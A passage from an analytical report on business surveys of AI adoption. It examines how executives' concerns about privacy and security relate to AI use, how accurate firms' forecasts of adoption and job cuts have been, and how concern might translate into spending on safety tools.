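Organisation size explains some of the gap. Organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue were more likely than the smallest to report a large effect from AI (33 per cent against 25) and to be concerned (56 per cent against 42), but 56 per cent is still well below 69. Another possible cause is that the same executive rated both AI's impact and its risk, and someone who thinks AI is important will tend to rate both highly.

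AI can also affect an organisation that doesn't use it. A translation agency whose customers are switching to chatbots might say that AI affects its business model extensively. Most of the 453 were probably users, though, since 73 per cent of them said AI was giving them a strategic advantage.

Heavy use does not always lead to concern. Mining had the highest share of executives reporting a large impact from AI (45 per cent), but also the highest share saying AI risk was unimportant to their organisation (37 per cent). In finance, insurance and property, only 27 per cent reported a large impact, but 54 per cent were concerned. The mining figures are imprecise because only 35 people responded. Still, Beasley and colleagues give driverless haulage and predictive maintenance as typical uses in mining, and neither needs much personal data, whereas a bank's AI may handle its customers' finances.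 North American executives were the least likely to report a large impact (19 per cent) and the most likely to call AI a top-ten risk (27 per cent), so the amount of use is only one source of concern.

Statistics Canada found a similar pattern when it asked businesses what limited their use of AI. In its *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026), 13.4 per cent of businesses cited cybersecurity or privacy concerns, the most common barrier. The share was 30.9 per cent in information and cultural industries, where AI use was also highest. It was 30.0 per cent at businesses with 100 or more employees, but 11.6 per cent at those with one to four.

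Part of the difference by size arises because 41.4 per cent of the smallest businesses considered AI irrelevant to them, against 21.3 per cent of the largest. A business with no use for AI has little reason to name a barrier. If none of these businesses named one, the shares among the rest would be about 20 per cent for the smallest businesses and 38 per cent for the largest, still nearly double.

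Canadian information companies were also the most likely to cite cost, regulation and a shortage of skilled workers as obstacles. Companies that try hard to use AI run into many kinds of obstacles, so when a large share of companies report barriers, that can reflect efforts to adopt AI as well as reluctance to do so.

Experience with AI seems to make executives more confident about managing its risks. Cybersecurity Dive reports that in KPMG's quarterly survey, 20 per cent of organisations still experimenting with AI felt confident about managing its risks, compared with 49 per cent of those that KPMG calls AI leaders. This is consistent with the pattern in the other surveys, because a company can consider AI one of its ten biggest risks and also believe that it manages the risk well.

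### Why non-users stay away

If worry keeps companies from using AI, non-users should give it as a reason. In the United States, few did at first. *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers to the first BTOS supplement on AI, which ran from December 2023 to February 2024. Of the businesses that did not expect to use AI in the next six months, 80.9 per cent said it was not applicable to them, 7.3 per cent cited a lack of knowledge about what AI can do, and 6.6 per cent cited concerns about privacy or security. Some businesses may have called AI inapplicable because they knew little about it.

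Privacy had become much more prominent by the second supplement, from November 2025 to February 2026, at least in North Carolina. Smith reports in *Data Show Limited AI Adoption Among North Carolina Businesses* that about 63 per cent of the businesses with no plans to use AI thought it did not apply to them. Roughly 22 per cent cited a lack of knowledge, about the same share cited privacy or security, and only 7 per cent cited cost. According to the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*, the state's rates of AI use and planned use are within about one percentage point of the national rates. Its non-users are therefore probably a reasonable guide to non-users nationally, although the comparison does not cover their reasons for not using AI.

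Smith warns against comparing the new results directly with earlier ones, because the questionnaire now asks about more than AI used in production. For example, a plumber who saw no use for AI in fixing pipes might see a use for it in sending invoices, and would then have to think about customers' data.

The group of non-users has also shrunk, which could raise the share citing privacy even if no business became more worried. Counting those that cited privacy as a share of all businesses removes this effect. In the first supplement, 6.6 per cent of businesses expected to use AI, so at most 93 per cent could have given reasons for not using it, and at most 6 per cent of all businesses cited privacy (0.066 × 93 ≈ 6). In North Carolina, 56.4 per cent had no plans to use AI, and 22 per cent of those cited privacy, or about 12 per cent of all businesses. Privacy concern among non-users therefore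 seems to have at least doubled while AI use was growing, so it did not prevent that growth, though it may have slowed it.

European non-users seem far more worried. *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, by the AI Council, an advisory body to the Bulgarian Chamber of Commerce and Industry (BCCI), reports Eurostat's 2025 figures. A lack of expertise was the most common reason for not using AI, at 70.3 per cent, followed by unclear legal consequences at 53.6 per cent and privacy at 52.7 per cent. AI World adds that 38.4 per cent considered the cost too high. Only 17.8 per cent said AI was not useful to them.

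But these percentages cover only the 11.1 per cent of surveyed enterprises that had considered AI and were not using it. About 20 per cent were using AI. The other 69 per cent had never considered it, so Eurostat has no reasons from them. Most of that 69 per cent would probably have chosen "not applicable" in the American survey.

| | United States, 2023–24 | North Carolina, 2025–26 | European Union, 2025 |
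|---|---|---|---|
| Who gives reasons | Businesses not expecting to use AI | Businesses not planning to use AI | Enterprises that considered AI but do not use it |
| Not applicable or not useful | 80.9% | 63% | 17.8% |
| Lack of knowledge or expertise | 7.3% | 22% | 70.3% |
| Privacy (and security, in the US) | 6.6% | 22% | 52.7% |
| Non-users citing privacy, as a share of all businesses | At most 6% | About 12% | About 6% |

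As a share of all businesses, non-users with privacy concerns are about twice as common in North Carolina as in the EU, which reverses the order. The comparison is rough because the European survey excludes financial companies and those with fewer than ten employees.

In *Why European businesses are not using AI tools*, Markeviciute (2026) reports that only about 2 per cent of medium-sized and large companies say AI is not useful to them, and infers that most see its potential value. The 2 per cent is easy to misread because it leaves out companies that have never considered AI, which are the most likely to see no use for it.

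Markeviciute also gives results by company size, as shares of all enterprises, including AI users. Privacy concerns were among the reasons for not using AI at 9.3 per cent of large companies and 8.0 per cent of medium-sized ones. But 55 per cent of large companies already used AI, against 30 per cent of medium-sized ones, so among non-users alone, about 21 per cent of large companies and 11 per cent of medium-sized ones cited privacy. Large non-users also cited lack of expertise more often, at 23 against 15 per cent. Large companies without AI have probably looked into it more often than medium-sized ones, and so know more reasons to hesitate.

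A similar pattern appears across countries. Medium-sized companies in Denmark and Finland were among the most likely to cite a lack of expertise, yet Eurostat's *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026) ranks Denmark first and Finland second in the EU for AI use.

Among European companies that had considered AI but were not using it, the share citing privacy rose from 48.8 per cent in 2024 to 52.7 per cent in 2025. The share could have risen even if no company became more worried. When companies held back only by cost find a cheaper product and start using AI, they leave the group, and companies with privacy problems make up a larger share of those that remain.

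Worry seems to matter less in Britain. The Office for National Statistics found that AI use among businesses with ten or more employees rose from around 12 per cent in late 2023 to around 35 per cent in June 2026. Forty-one per cent said nothing had prevented or delayed their adoption of AI in the previous three months. Businesses cited lack of expertise and cost as barriers more often than regulation or employees' concerns.

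A rare concern can still have a large effect where it occurs. The UK government's *AI Adoption Research* found that the most common barriers for businesses were having no identified need for AI and lacking the skills to use it, but that ethical concerns were a more significant barrier. For example, if 5 per cent of companies refuse to use AI on principle, they may hold back adoption more than 20 per cent that consider privacy a nuisance.

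The European figures give a rough upper limit on how many companies privacy concerns keep from starting to use AI. If every enterprise that cited privacy had adopted AI, its use in the EU would have been about 26 per cent instead of 20. The true effect must be smaller, because many of these companies had other problems too. With 52.7 per cent citing privacy and 70.3 per cent citing expertise, at least 23 per cent must have cited both, which is 44 per cent of those worried about privacy. This limit does not apply to companies that already use AI and might use more if they worried less.

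### Concern and adoption over time

AI agents are a good test of whether concern holds adoption back, because so many specialists name security as the main obstacle to scaling them. Tinkoff and colleagues report that the share of respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue who were scaling agents rose from 27 per cent in 2025 to 40 per cent in 2026. At smaller organisations it stayed at 22 per cent. The 2026 survey had 595 large-company respondents. If the 2025 sample was similar in size, the margin of error on the rise would be about five points, so a 13-point rise is too large to be chance.

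If security concerns were the main influence on how fast companies adopt AI, large companies should have adopted it more slowly than small ones, assuming they worry more elsewhere, as they do in Canada. Large companies may have moved faster because they have the money and security staff to address the risks. Smaller companies might worry less but still be unable to afford the safeguards they need to proceed.

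Chief executives' worries about AI and their spending plans also rose together. In the Conference Board's February survey, the share naming AI as a top risk reached 60 per cent, and the share planning to increase capital spending rose to 35 per cent, from 22 per cent the quarter before. CIO Dive links the rise in spending plans to the challenges of AI.

The link is weak evidence that worry encourages investment. Capital spending includes factories, vehicles and offices as well as computers. The chief executives who worried about AI may not have been the ones who planned to spend more, since the 60 per cent and the 35 per cent could be separate groups. Axios connects the spending plans to a general recovery in confidence, which rose 11 points to 59 on a scale where scores above 50 are positive.

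The next quarter fits that explanation less well. Georgia CEO reports that confidence turned negative again in May, while the share of chief executives planning to raise capital spending rose further. Constellation Research's *CEO confidence tanks in Q2, but capex plans steady* puts that share at 37 per cent. The increase from 35 per cent is about three people in a survey of 141, so spending plans held steady while confidence fell. That could be because of AI, or because large companies do not rewrite their investment budgets every quarter.

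In 2023 some companies were worried enough about chatbots to ban or restrict them. Samsung banned them in May, after engineers pasted confidential source code into ChatGPT. JPMorgan Chase restricted ChatGPT in February, but by the summer of 2024 it was giving tens of thousands of employees its own assistant, which ran on OpenAI's technology. Caution seems to have delayed chatbots at JPMorgan and changed which kind employees used, but not to have kept them out permanently. Two famous companies are not a representative sample, though, and a company that quietly kept its ban would attract little attention.

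Cloud computing is a longer precedent. Around 2010, IT managers regularly named security as a leading obstacle to keeping data and software on an outside provider's computers, and most large companies later moved a great deal there anyway. A technology can evidently become normal while security is the top worry. But nobody knows how fast companies would have moved if they had trusted cloud providers from the start. People also remember this precedent because the technology succeeded. In Europe, by contrast, public worry about genetically modified crops led to laws and shopping habits that kept most of them off the market.

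### How worry can slow adoption and still go with it

Worry may hold back the use of AI even when both are rising, as the effect of cost illustrates. Tinkoff and colleagues found that one in five respondents at organisations using AI had limited that use because of operating costs, including the cost of tokens. The share was 25 per cent in technology and 12 per cent in consumer goods and retail, although technology companies lead in the use of agents. High performers, McKinsey's term for the organisations that gain most from AI, were about three times as likely as others to have limited their use of coding agents because of cost.

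Companies that use AI heavily have larger bills, even though the bills make them use it less than they otherwise would. Worry could also rise with use and still hold it back.

The example below uses invented numbers for 200 companies. AI would be very useful to half of them and of little use to the rest. Without worry, 80 per cent of the first group and 10 per cent of the second would adopt it. Worry lowers those rates to 60 and 5 per cent, but worry is much more common in the first group.

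| | Worried companies | Of which adopt AI | Unworried companies | Of which adopt AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI very useful | 60 | 36 (60%) | 40 | 32 (80%) |
| AI of little use | 20 | 1 (5%) | 80 | 8 (10%) |
| **All** | **80** | **37 (46%)** | **120** | **40 (33%)** |

Worry reduces the number of adopters from 90 to 77. Simply comparing worried and unworried companies would hide this effect, because the two groups have very different reasons to use AI. In a survey, 46 per cent of worried companies would report using AI, compared with 33 per cent of unworried ones, and an analyst might conclude that worry does not reduce adoption, or even increases it. Comparing only companies to which AI was equally useful would reveal the effect, but few surveys measure how useful AI would be to a company that does not have it.

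### Effects on where and how companies use AI

Adoption rates also don't show how companies restrict the AI they adopt. In the KPMG survey that Cybersecurity Dive covered, three-quarters of senior leaders were worried about AI's cybersecurity and privacy risks, and more than half of organisations were deploying agents. But 43 per cent had identified high-risk uses in which they would not let agents act on their own, and nearly 60 per cent planned to have employees validate every agent output.

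Restrictions like these can greatly reduce how much a company uses an agent. Suppose an agent could answer 1,000 customer emails a day and an employee can check 100. A company that checks every answer needs ten employees to use the agent fully. If it has only two, the agent will answer 200 emails a day, a fifth of its capacity. A survey would count the company as a user of agents either way.

The true shares may be lower, because executives described their own policies and checking every output sounds responsible. Companies may also restrict agents because the agents make too many mistakes. If so, companies would loosen the restrictions as the technology improved, even if executives remained just as worried.

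The organisations McKinsey classes as high performers are more likely than others to be working to reduce several AI risks, including unauthorised or unintended actions by AI. They are also more than three times as likely to be scaling agents in most business functions. Safeguards may have allowed them to scale agents faster, as McKinsey and PwC would argue, or they may have needed more safeguards because they had more agents. The figures fit both explanations, because the survey included only 92 high performers and didn't record which came first.

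Worry can also limit use after a company buys AI, because employees decide whether to work with it. *Why your employees aren't using AI* (Jones, 2026) reports a Gallup survey in which nearly half of the workers who did not use AI had ethical objections to it or concerns about data privacy and security. Others feared that AI would replace them or felt unprepared to use it. Surveys that ask executives about their concerns would not capture these objections.

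The type of work also affects adoption. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) compared actual use with scores that predict which occupations generative AI is most likely to affect. The scores explained between 5 and 53 per cent of the variation in adoption across occupations, depending on the score. Clerical and administrative workers used AI less than the scores predicted, which Bick and colleagues suggest may be due to modest technology skills and compliance or data privacy barriers. Workers with a lot of autonomy used AI more than predicted.

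If privacy rules are part of the reason, worry is holding back AI in the office work where forecasters expect it to have large effects. A company could still report that it uses AI because its marketing team does, even if its payroll clerks are not allowed to use it. A forecaster who wants to know how deeply AI spreads through a company would therefore do better to ask which departments have restrictions than how worried the chief executive is.

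### Separating cause from effect

Following the same companies over time would help show whether concern or use comes first. The Census Bureau already has much of the data, because it contacts the same businesses every twelve weeks. Researchers could check whether businesses that cited privacy in the winter of 2025–26 later adopted AI more slowly than others.

The result would depend on which businesses are compared. A business worried about privacy has at least thought about using AI, so it will probably adopt it sooner than one that sees no use for AI, even if the worry slows it down. A fairer comparison would be with businesses of the same size and sector that cited cost or a lack of skills. This would show whether privacy is a stronger barrier than those two, but not how fast a business with no barriers would have adopted AI.

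McKinsey could do something similar on a smaller scale, since 552 people answered both its 2025 and 2026 surveys. If organisations that were working to reduce the risk of unauthorised actions in 2025 then scaled agents faster than similar organisations that were not, this would support the view that safeguards speed up deployment. It would not prove it, because organisations planning a large rollout may introduce safeguards in advance.

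An experiment could rule out that explanation. Researchers could give a random half of a group of managers a detailed account of a real data leak through a chatbot, then ask all of them to approve or reject the same hypothetical AI projects. Because the split is random, the researchers could attribute a clear difference in approvals to the account. However, rejecting a hypothetical project has no consequences for a manager, and the effect of reading about a leak may fade within weeks. Records of the managers' real decisions over the following year would be much better evidence.

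Sudden bans provide another kind of natural experiment. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered a halt to ChatGPT's processing of Italians' data, and OpenAI withdrew the service from the country for about four weeks. Companies in France and Spain kept their access, so researchers can compare them with similar Italian companies before, during and after the ban to see how much work depended on ChatGPT and how many people got around the block. The comparison is less useful for estimating how worry inside companies affects adoption, because a worried executive has options that the ban didn't leave Italian companies, such as allowing a chatbot for some tasks or paying for a version with stronger privacy controls.

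## Do companies do what they tell surveys they expect to do?

Companies have been fairly good at predicting whether they will use AI, but bad at predicting how many jobs it will replace. The best evidence on use comes from the BTOS. *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, a working paper by Highfill and Samuels that the US Bureau of Economic Analysis published in July 2026, compares the share of businesses expecting to use AI within six months with the share using it six months later. The bureau's summary of the paper, *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*, puts the average error within two percentage points, with large differences between industries.

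AI adoption was at first slower than businesses expected, then briefly faster, and more recently close to what they expected. TechInformed reports that in the third quarter of 2023, businesses expected the share using AI to grow by more than 25 per cent in six months, but it grew by 14 per cent. In the fourth quarter of 2025, just over 20 per cent of businesses expected to be using AI in six months, and just over 21 per cent were using it in the second quarter of 2026.

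Other published figures allow some rough checks.

| When businesses answered | Share expecting to use AI within six months | Share using it about six months later |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 6.6% | About 5.7% |
| Start of 2025 | About 9% | About 9% |
| November 2025–January 2026 | 22% | About 21% |
| April 2026 | At most about 23% | 24.6% |

Allen's growth figures imply the 5.7 per cent rate for September 2024, and the second row also comes from Allen. The plans in the last two rows come from Bonney and colleagues and from Grundy and Breaux. The matching rates of use come from *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a tabulation of Census Bureau results by the healthcare AI consultancy Kent Applied. The last row suggests that adoption may again be exceeding expectations.

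We can't properly compare the plans that businesses stated between about April and September 2025 with what they later did, because the bureau broadened its question before the six-month forecast period ended. It changed the wording again on 19 October 2026 and now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI" (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The second change seems to have had little effect so far, since the rate was 24.6 per cent just before it and 24.2 per cent just after.

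### Whether two points is a small error

AI use was low and rising slowly for most of the period, so even a simple forecast would have had a small average error. Use went from 3.7 per cent of businesses in September 2023 to about 10 per cent two years later, or roughly 1.6 points every six months. A forecaster who always predicted no change would have been wrong by about 1.6 points on average, compared with two points for forecasts based on businesses' stated plans.

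The early miss also looks smaller in percentage points than in growth rates. About 4 per cent of businesses used AI, so expected growth of 25 per cent was one percentage point and actual growth of 14 per cent was about half a point. Businesses expected nearly twice as much growth as they got, but the difference was only about half a point.

The plans from the winter of 2025–26 are a harder test because use was rising faster. About 18 per cent of businesses were using AI, and 22 per cent expected to be using it within six months. Most of the 22 per cent were presumably existing users who meant to continue, which is easy to predict correctly, so the expected rise of four points is more informative. The actual rise was about three points.

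The plans were clearly more accurate than a forecast of no change, which would have been three points too low, but no more accurate than a simple trend. Under the old wording, use had grown by 3.9 points in a year. Adding half of that to 18 per cent gives about 20 per cent, which is one point too low, while the plans were one point too high. Extrapolating the old growth rate of 68 per cent a year would have given about 23 per cent, which is two points too high. A forecaster who uses the plans does not have to choose between the two trends.

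It is unclear whether businesses overestimated or underestimated their use that winter. Bonney and colleagues' figure for expected use is higher than the one TechInformed reports, and the fortnightly rates of actual use in the second quarter of 2026 ranged from 19.5 to 21.7 per cent. An analyst could find a small error in either direction, depending on which round they chose.

Companies' stated plans may be most useful when a trend is about to change, since extrapolation cannot anticipate that. Goldschlag dates the upturn in plans to August 2024, several months before actual use sped up at the beginning of 2025. But this is one turning point, and Goldschlag identified it afterwards. A forecaster in August 2024 would have had to judge whether the rise in plans was real from a few noisy survey rounds.

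Highfill and Samuels call the pattern of errors a "learning curve", meaning that businesses have become better at judging where they can use AI. That is plausible, but businesses that learned nothing could also make forecasts that are first too high, then too low, then nearly right. This would happen if they always expected moderate growth while actual growth was slow, then fast, then moderate. The Census Bureau also replaces its sample every year, so few businesses get much practice at answering the question. The Bureau of Economic Analysis says that only a longer series can confirm the improvement.

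### Industries and individual companies

In November 2025, by Goldschlag's figures, businesses in finance and in professional services, two of the biggest users of AI, expected their rates of use to rise by about three points in six months. TechInformed reports that both sectors underestimated the growth that followed. There was some reason to expect more in finance, where Allen found that the rate rose by 9.3 points in the year to September 2025 under the old wording. Manufacturing, wholesale trade and education, where fewer businesses used AI, expected larger rises of five to six points.

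Part of the variation between industries is sampling error. If a sector's rates of current and expected use each have a standard error of two points, the middle of Goldschlag's range, the gap between them has a standard error of about 2.8 points (√(2² + 2²)), and chance alone could produce a gap of more than five points in either direction. A sector's businesses can therefore appear to have predicted badly even if they did exactly what they said they would. Averaging six survey rounds, about three months' worth, would reduce that margin to a little over two points.

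Even a perfect forecast for a whole industry would not show that each company correctly predicted what it would do. Suppose that 180 of 1,000 businesses use AI and will continue, and that another 40 plan to start. Six months later there are 28 new users. All 28 may have planned to start, in which case 70 per cent of the planners followed through. But if only eight had planned to start and the other 20 had said they would not use AI, just 20 per cent of the planners followed through. In both cases, 22 per cent of businesses expected to use AI and 20.8 per cent did.

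The difference hardly affects a forecast of total adoption, but it matters to a vendor choosing whom to call, because a list of 40 planners could contain 28 customers or only eight. Census researchers could find out which figure is closer by matching each business's plan with its own answer 24 weeks later. This would work only for businesses that replied both times, which are probably better organised than the rest and may be better at keeping to plans.

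### The job cuts that mostly did not happen

McKinsey's respondents were much less accurate about jobs. In the summer of 2025, 32 per cent of those at organisations using AI expected it to reduce their total workforce over the next year. In May and June 2026, 14 per cent reported a reduction over the past year, according to Tinkoff and colleagues. In every business function on the questionnaire, the share reporting cuts was smaller than the share that had predicted them.

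| Effect of AI on total workforce | Expected in 2025 for the next year | Reported in 2026 for the past year | Expected in 2026 for the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decrease | 32% | 14% | 39% |
| Little or no change | 43% | 66% | 43% |
| Increase | 13% | 8% | 10% |
| Do not know | 12% | 13% | 8% |

Respondents expected AI to change the size of their workforce about twice as often as they later said it had. They overestimated increases as well as decreases, so pessimism about jobs cannot fully explain the gap.

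The two surveys were only ten or eleven months apart, so some of the expected cuts could still have come before the year was up, but the remaining month or two was unlikely to close a gap of 18 percentage points. A change in who answered is not a good explanation either, because Tinkoff and colleagues found the same pattern among the 552 people who completed both surveys. They do not say whether the people who predicted cuts were the ones who later reported them, which would test individual accuracy.

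Official data also point to few job losses. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports answers to a BTOS question about AI's effect on a business's total employment in the previous six months. Between November 2025 and February 2026, 2.0 per cent said AI had reduced employment, 2.3 per cent said it had increased it, and 95.7 per cent reported no change. The answers two years earlier were almost the same. These are probably percentages of businesses that use AI, because 5.4 per cent reported a change in the first round, when only about 5 per cent of all businesses used AI.

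The Census figure of 2 per cent is far below McKinsey's 14 per cent, even though McKinsey counts only changes of at least 3 per cent of the workforce. McKinsey asked about twelve months instead of six, and its respondents work at larger organisations that probably use AI more. Company size may not matter much, since Tabarrok found similar answers from small and large businesses.

Some of AI's effects on jobs may be hard for respondents to see. Yotzov and colleagues asked some of the British executives who expected AI to reduce employment how this would happen. They expected about two-thirds of the reduction to come from hiring fewer people. A manager who would notice a redundancy may not notice that the company never advertised a post. Even an executive who knows that the workforce shrank by 5 per cent has to guess how much of that was due to AI and how much to weak sales.

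In 2026, 39 per cent of McKinsey's respondents expected job cuts in the coming year, up from 32 per cent in the previous survey. Only 14 per cent reported cuts after that earlier forecast. If the ratio is the same this time (14 ÷ 32 ≈ 0.44), about 17 per cent will report cuts in 2027. That is a better starting estimate than 39 per cent, but it rests on one year of data. It could be too low, because large organisations are scaling AI agents faster than in 2025, and a company that has tested agents for a year may be closer to cutting jobs than one that has not tried them.

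### What early adopters wanted from AI

Companies can also be wrong about what AI will do for them. Highfill and Samuels used the Census Bureau's 2019 Annual Business Survey, which asked businesses why they had adopted AI between 2016 and 2018. The most common reasons were to improve the quality or reliability of processes, replace outdated processes, automate tasks and expand the range of goods or services. Highfill and Samuels then used official data to compare later output, inputs and productivity between industries where each motive was strong and those where it was weaker.

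In the clearest result, reported by TechInformed, industries where businesses' desire to offer more was relatively strong had faster growth in labour productivity and in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that more labour, equipment and purchased supplies cannot explain. Highfill and Samuels also found that uses of AI were associated with heavier use of research and development. They suggest that businesses may be planning larger changes that have yet to appear in the data.

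Automation had less predictable results. Industries that wanted to automate tasks did not see a statistically significant relative fall in labour's contribution to growth, but they used more capital and bought fewer services from other companies. AI may have replaced work those companies had been paying outsiders to do, in which case the job losses would appear in some other industry, but the data cannot confirm this.

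These findings are weak evidence that the early adopters failed to get what they wanted. Yotzov and colleagues cite estimates, based on the same 2019 survey, that about 3 per cent of firms used AI and employed about 13 per cent of workers. If all those firms had cut their workforces by 10 per cent, total employment would have fallen by only 1.3 per cent, and an ordinary change in demand could easily hide that. With several motives and outcomes to compare, a few links may also look significant by chance. The AI of 2016 to 2018 was mostly prediction and classification software, so we can infer little from its results about chatbots or agents.

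A motive is also less specific than a plan. A company that gives "to automate tasks" as its reason for adopting AI has not said how many tasks, by when, or whether anyone will lose a job. The Bureau of Economic Analysis concludes that forecasters of AI's economic effects should allow for how uncertain and inconsistent business expectations are.

### Why some expectations come true more often

For decades, market researchers have studied the similar question of how many people who say they will buy a product actually do. In a 2007 review, Morwitz, Steckel and Gupta found that stated intentions predicted purchases better over short periods than long ones, for existing products than new ones, and for particular brands or models than broad categories. Intentions were also better at predicting how many people would try a product than at predicting its total sales.

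The BTOS plan question does well on most of these points. It covers six months, and "will this business be using AI" is close to asking whether someone will try a product. Many respondents run small businesses and can decide to buy a subscription themselves. McKinsey's question about jobs covers a year and concerns a consequence of using AI, which depends on how well the technology works, how much customers buy and how many people resign. McKinsey's respondents also include middle managers and staff who manage nobody, and few of them would decide the size of the workforce.

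The same reasoning suggests caution about plans for AI agents. A company that has used chatbots for two years knows roughly what another subscription would involve, but one that plans to give an agent control of its invoices has little experience to go on and may discover halfway through that its data are disorganized. "We will deploy an agent to match supplier invoices by March" would be a much better basis for a forecast than "we will scale agents next year", because it names the product, the use and the date.

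Executives can forecast well when the subject is familiar. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed 734 financial executives, most of them from a panel that Duke University and the Federal Reserve Banks of Richmond and Atlanta survey every quarter. In the paper's *Internet Appendix*, they compare the panel's year-ahead forecasts of revenue, prices, wages and unit costs with what the same companies later reported. When averaged by sector and year, the forecasts were close to the results across 14 sectors from 2022 to 2025.

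Averaging cancels many individual errors, so this is mainly evidence that the forecasts are accurate in aggregate. The panel also failed to predict the strong recovery in sales in 2021, after the first year of the pandemic. Finance chiefs seem to forecast well when next year resembles this one, but it may not where AI is concerned.

Investment is closer to the decisions that matter for AI, because a finance chief often controls the budget. In a 2016 study cited by Baslandze and colleagues, Gennaioli, Ma and Shleifer used the Duke survey and found that finance chiefs' forecasts of earnings and investment tracked results over the following twelve months. But they also found that past earnings predicted the errors in the earnings forecasts, which suggests that executives put too much weight on recent results. After a good year with AI, executives might similarly expect too much of the next one.

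### Predictions still waiting for a result

Yotzov and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. More than nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's employment over the past three years, and 89 per cent reported none on productivity. On average, the same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent and cut employment by 0.7 per cent over the next three years. That cut would mean about 1.75 million fewer jobs across the four countries.

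The averages hide how few firms expect any change. Sixty-three per cent of firms expected no effect on employment, and 60 per cent expected none on productivity. Executives chose from five ranges, and Yotzov and colleagues gave each range a value, counting a small gain as 2.5 per cent and a gain of more than 5 per cent as 7.5. For productivity, 25 per cent of firms expected a small gain and 12 per cent a large one:

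0.25 × 2.5 + 0.12 × 7.5 ≈ 1.5

Including the few firms that expect a loss lowers the forecast to 1.4 per cent. Most of that comes from the 12 per cent of firms, and nobody knows how large a gain they expected. If they expected 15 per cent on average, the forecast would be about 2.3 per cent.

Yotzov and colleagues have some grounds for trusting their panels, because the American and British executives' year-ahead forecasts of their own sales and employment closely matched the results. However, executives can look up last year's sales and have usually forecast sales many times. For AI, they were asked to predict three years ahead what difference it will make, which nobody can look up even afterwards. Their good sales forecasts are therefore only weak evidence that their AI forecasts are good.

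The predictions have also changed quickly. In early 2025, British executives expected AI to reduce employment by 0.8 per cent over three years, and by the following winter they expected a 1.4 per cent reduction. Their expected productivity gain rose from 1.5 to 1.9 per cent. Executives may have learned something in those months, but a three-year forecast that changes this much in less than a year needs a wide margin of error. American employees told Yotzov and colleagues that they expected AI to raise employment at their own firms by 0.5 per cent, while American executives expected AI to reduce it by 1.2 per cent.

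The same executives may have underestimated AI adoption. Across the four countries, 69 per cent of firms used AI and 75 per cent expected to within three years. In Britain, the share using AI had risen from 61 to 71 per cent in about nine months. Growth has to slow as fewer firms are left to adopt, but a rise of only six points in three years would be an abrupt slowdown.

Companies in Baslandze and colleagues' survey made a prediction that can be checked sooner. Fifty-nine per cent invested in AI in 2025, and 85 per cent expected to in 2026. Some of that increase comes from a difference between the questions. A company counted as an investor in 2025 if it answered yes to a question about investing, but for 2026 it only had to enter an amount above zero. The amounts were often small, and the median company expected to spend $35,000. Analysts should score the amounts as well as the yes-or-no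 answers, because otherwise a company that planned to spend $300,000 and bought one $240 subscription would count as having kept its plan.

The executives also expected AI to reduce employment by less than 0.4 per cent in 2026, or about 500,000 jobs. Large companies expected a fall of 0.7 per cent, after reporting almost no effect in 2025. McKinsey's figure of 39 per cent is much higher but does not necessarily contradict this, because it is the share of organisations expecting a cut, not the share of jobs they expect to cut. If 39 per cent of employers, of average size, each cut 3 per cent of their workforce and the rest changed nothing, employment would fall by about 1.2 per cent.

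The productivity forecasts will be hard to check because executives may overstate past gains. When asked directly, they said that AI had raised labour productivity by an average of 1.8 per cent in 2025. Baslandze and colleagues calculated a gain of about 0.6 per cent from the effects on revenue and employment that the same executives reported. The researchers suggest that revenue takes time to catch up and that better quality may not show in sales yet. Until sales reflect these improvements, a company could report next year that AI had delivered the expected gain while its accounts showed only a third of it.

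## Does concern turn into spending on safety tools?

A company can worry about a risk, and even act on it, without buying anything. To forecast sales of safety tooling, an analyst has to follow companies all the way from worry to purchase:

demand = N × c × a × b × s

N is the number of firms in the market, and c is the share of them concerned about a risk. The share of concerned firms that act on the risk is a, and the share of those acting firms that buy something from an outside supplier is b. Each buyer spends an average of s a year.

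The example below uses a market of 10,000 firms in which each buyer spends $100,000.

| | Concerned (c) | Act (a) | Buy from outside (b) | Buyers | Yearly demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60% | 50% | 10% | 300 | $30 million |
| More concern | 74% | 50% | 10% | 370 | $37 million |
| More buying from outside | 60% | 50% | 40% | 1,200 | $120 million |

Increasing the share of firms that are concerned from 60 to 74 per cent raises demand by 23 per cent, while increasing the share that buy from outside from 10 to 40 per cent quadruples it. Even if every firm became concerned, demand would reach only $50 million, because 60 per cent were already concerned.

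The formula assumes that the share of concerned firms that act stays constant, but extra concern could make firms more likely to act. If that share rose from 50 to 60 per cent along with the rise in concern, demand would grow by 48 per cent instead of 23. The formula also leaves out firms that buy safeguards without being concerned, for example because a customer requires them.

### From concern to action

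The share of respondents to McKinsey's trust survey who considered inaccuracy a relevant risk rose from 60 to 74 per cent in a single year. Stanford HAI publishes the results for each risk from two waves of the survey, which it labels 2024 and 2025.

| Risk | Relevant, 2024 | Relevant, 2025 | Acting on it, 2024 | Acting on it, 2025 | Gap, 2024 | Gap, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 60% | 74% | 55% | 71% | 5 | 3 |
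| Cybersecurity | 66% | 72% | 53% | 61% | 13 | 11 |
| Regulatory compliance | 63% | 63% | 50% | 53% | 13 | 10 |
| Personal privacy | 60% | 54% | 46% | 44% | 14 | 10 |
| Intellectual property infringement | 57% | 51% | 38% | 40% | 19 | 11 |
| Unintended actions by AI | Not asked | 44% | Not asked | 29% | – | 15 |
| Explainability | 40% | 36% | 26% | 23% | 14 | 13 |
| Fairness | 34% | 30% | 29% | 22% | 5 | 8 |

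Most organisations that consider a risk relevant may well be acting on it. The share could be as high as 96 per cent for inaccuracy (71 ÷ 74) and 66 per cent for unintended actions. The true shares are lower if some organisations act on a risk they do not consider relevant.

However, a company can act on a risk while spending very little. For example, it can reduce inaccuracy by telling staff to check a chatbot's answers, which brings no revenue to a vendor. This may be why the gap for inaccuracy is so small.

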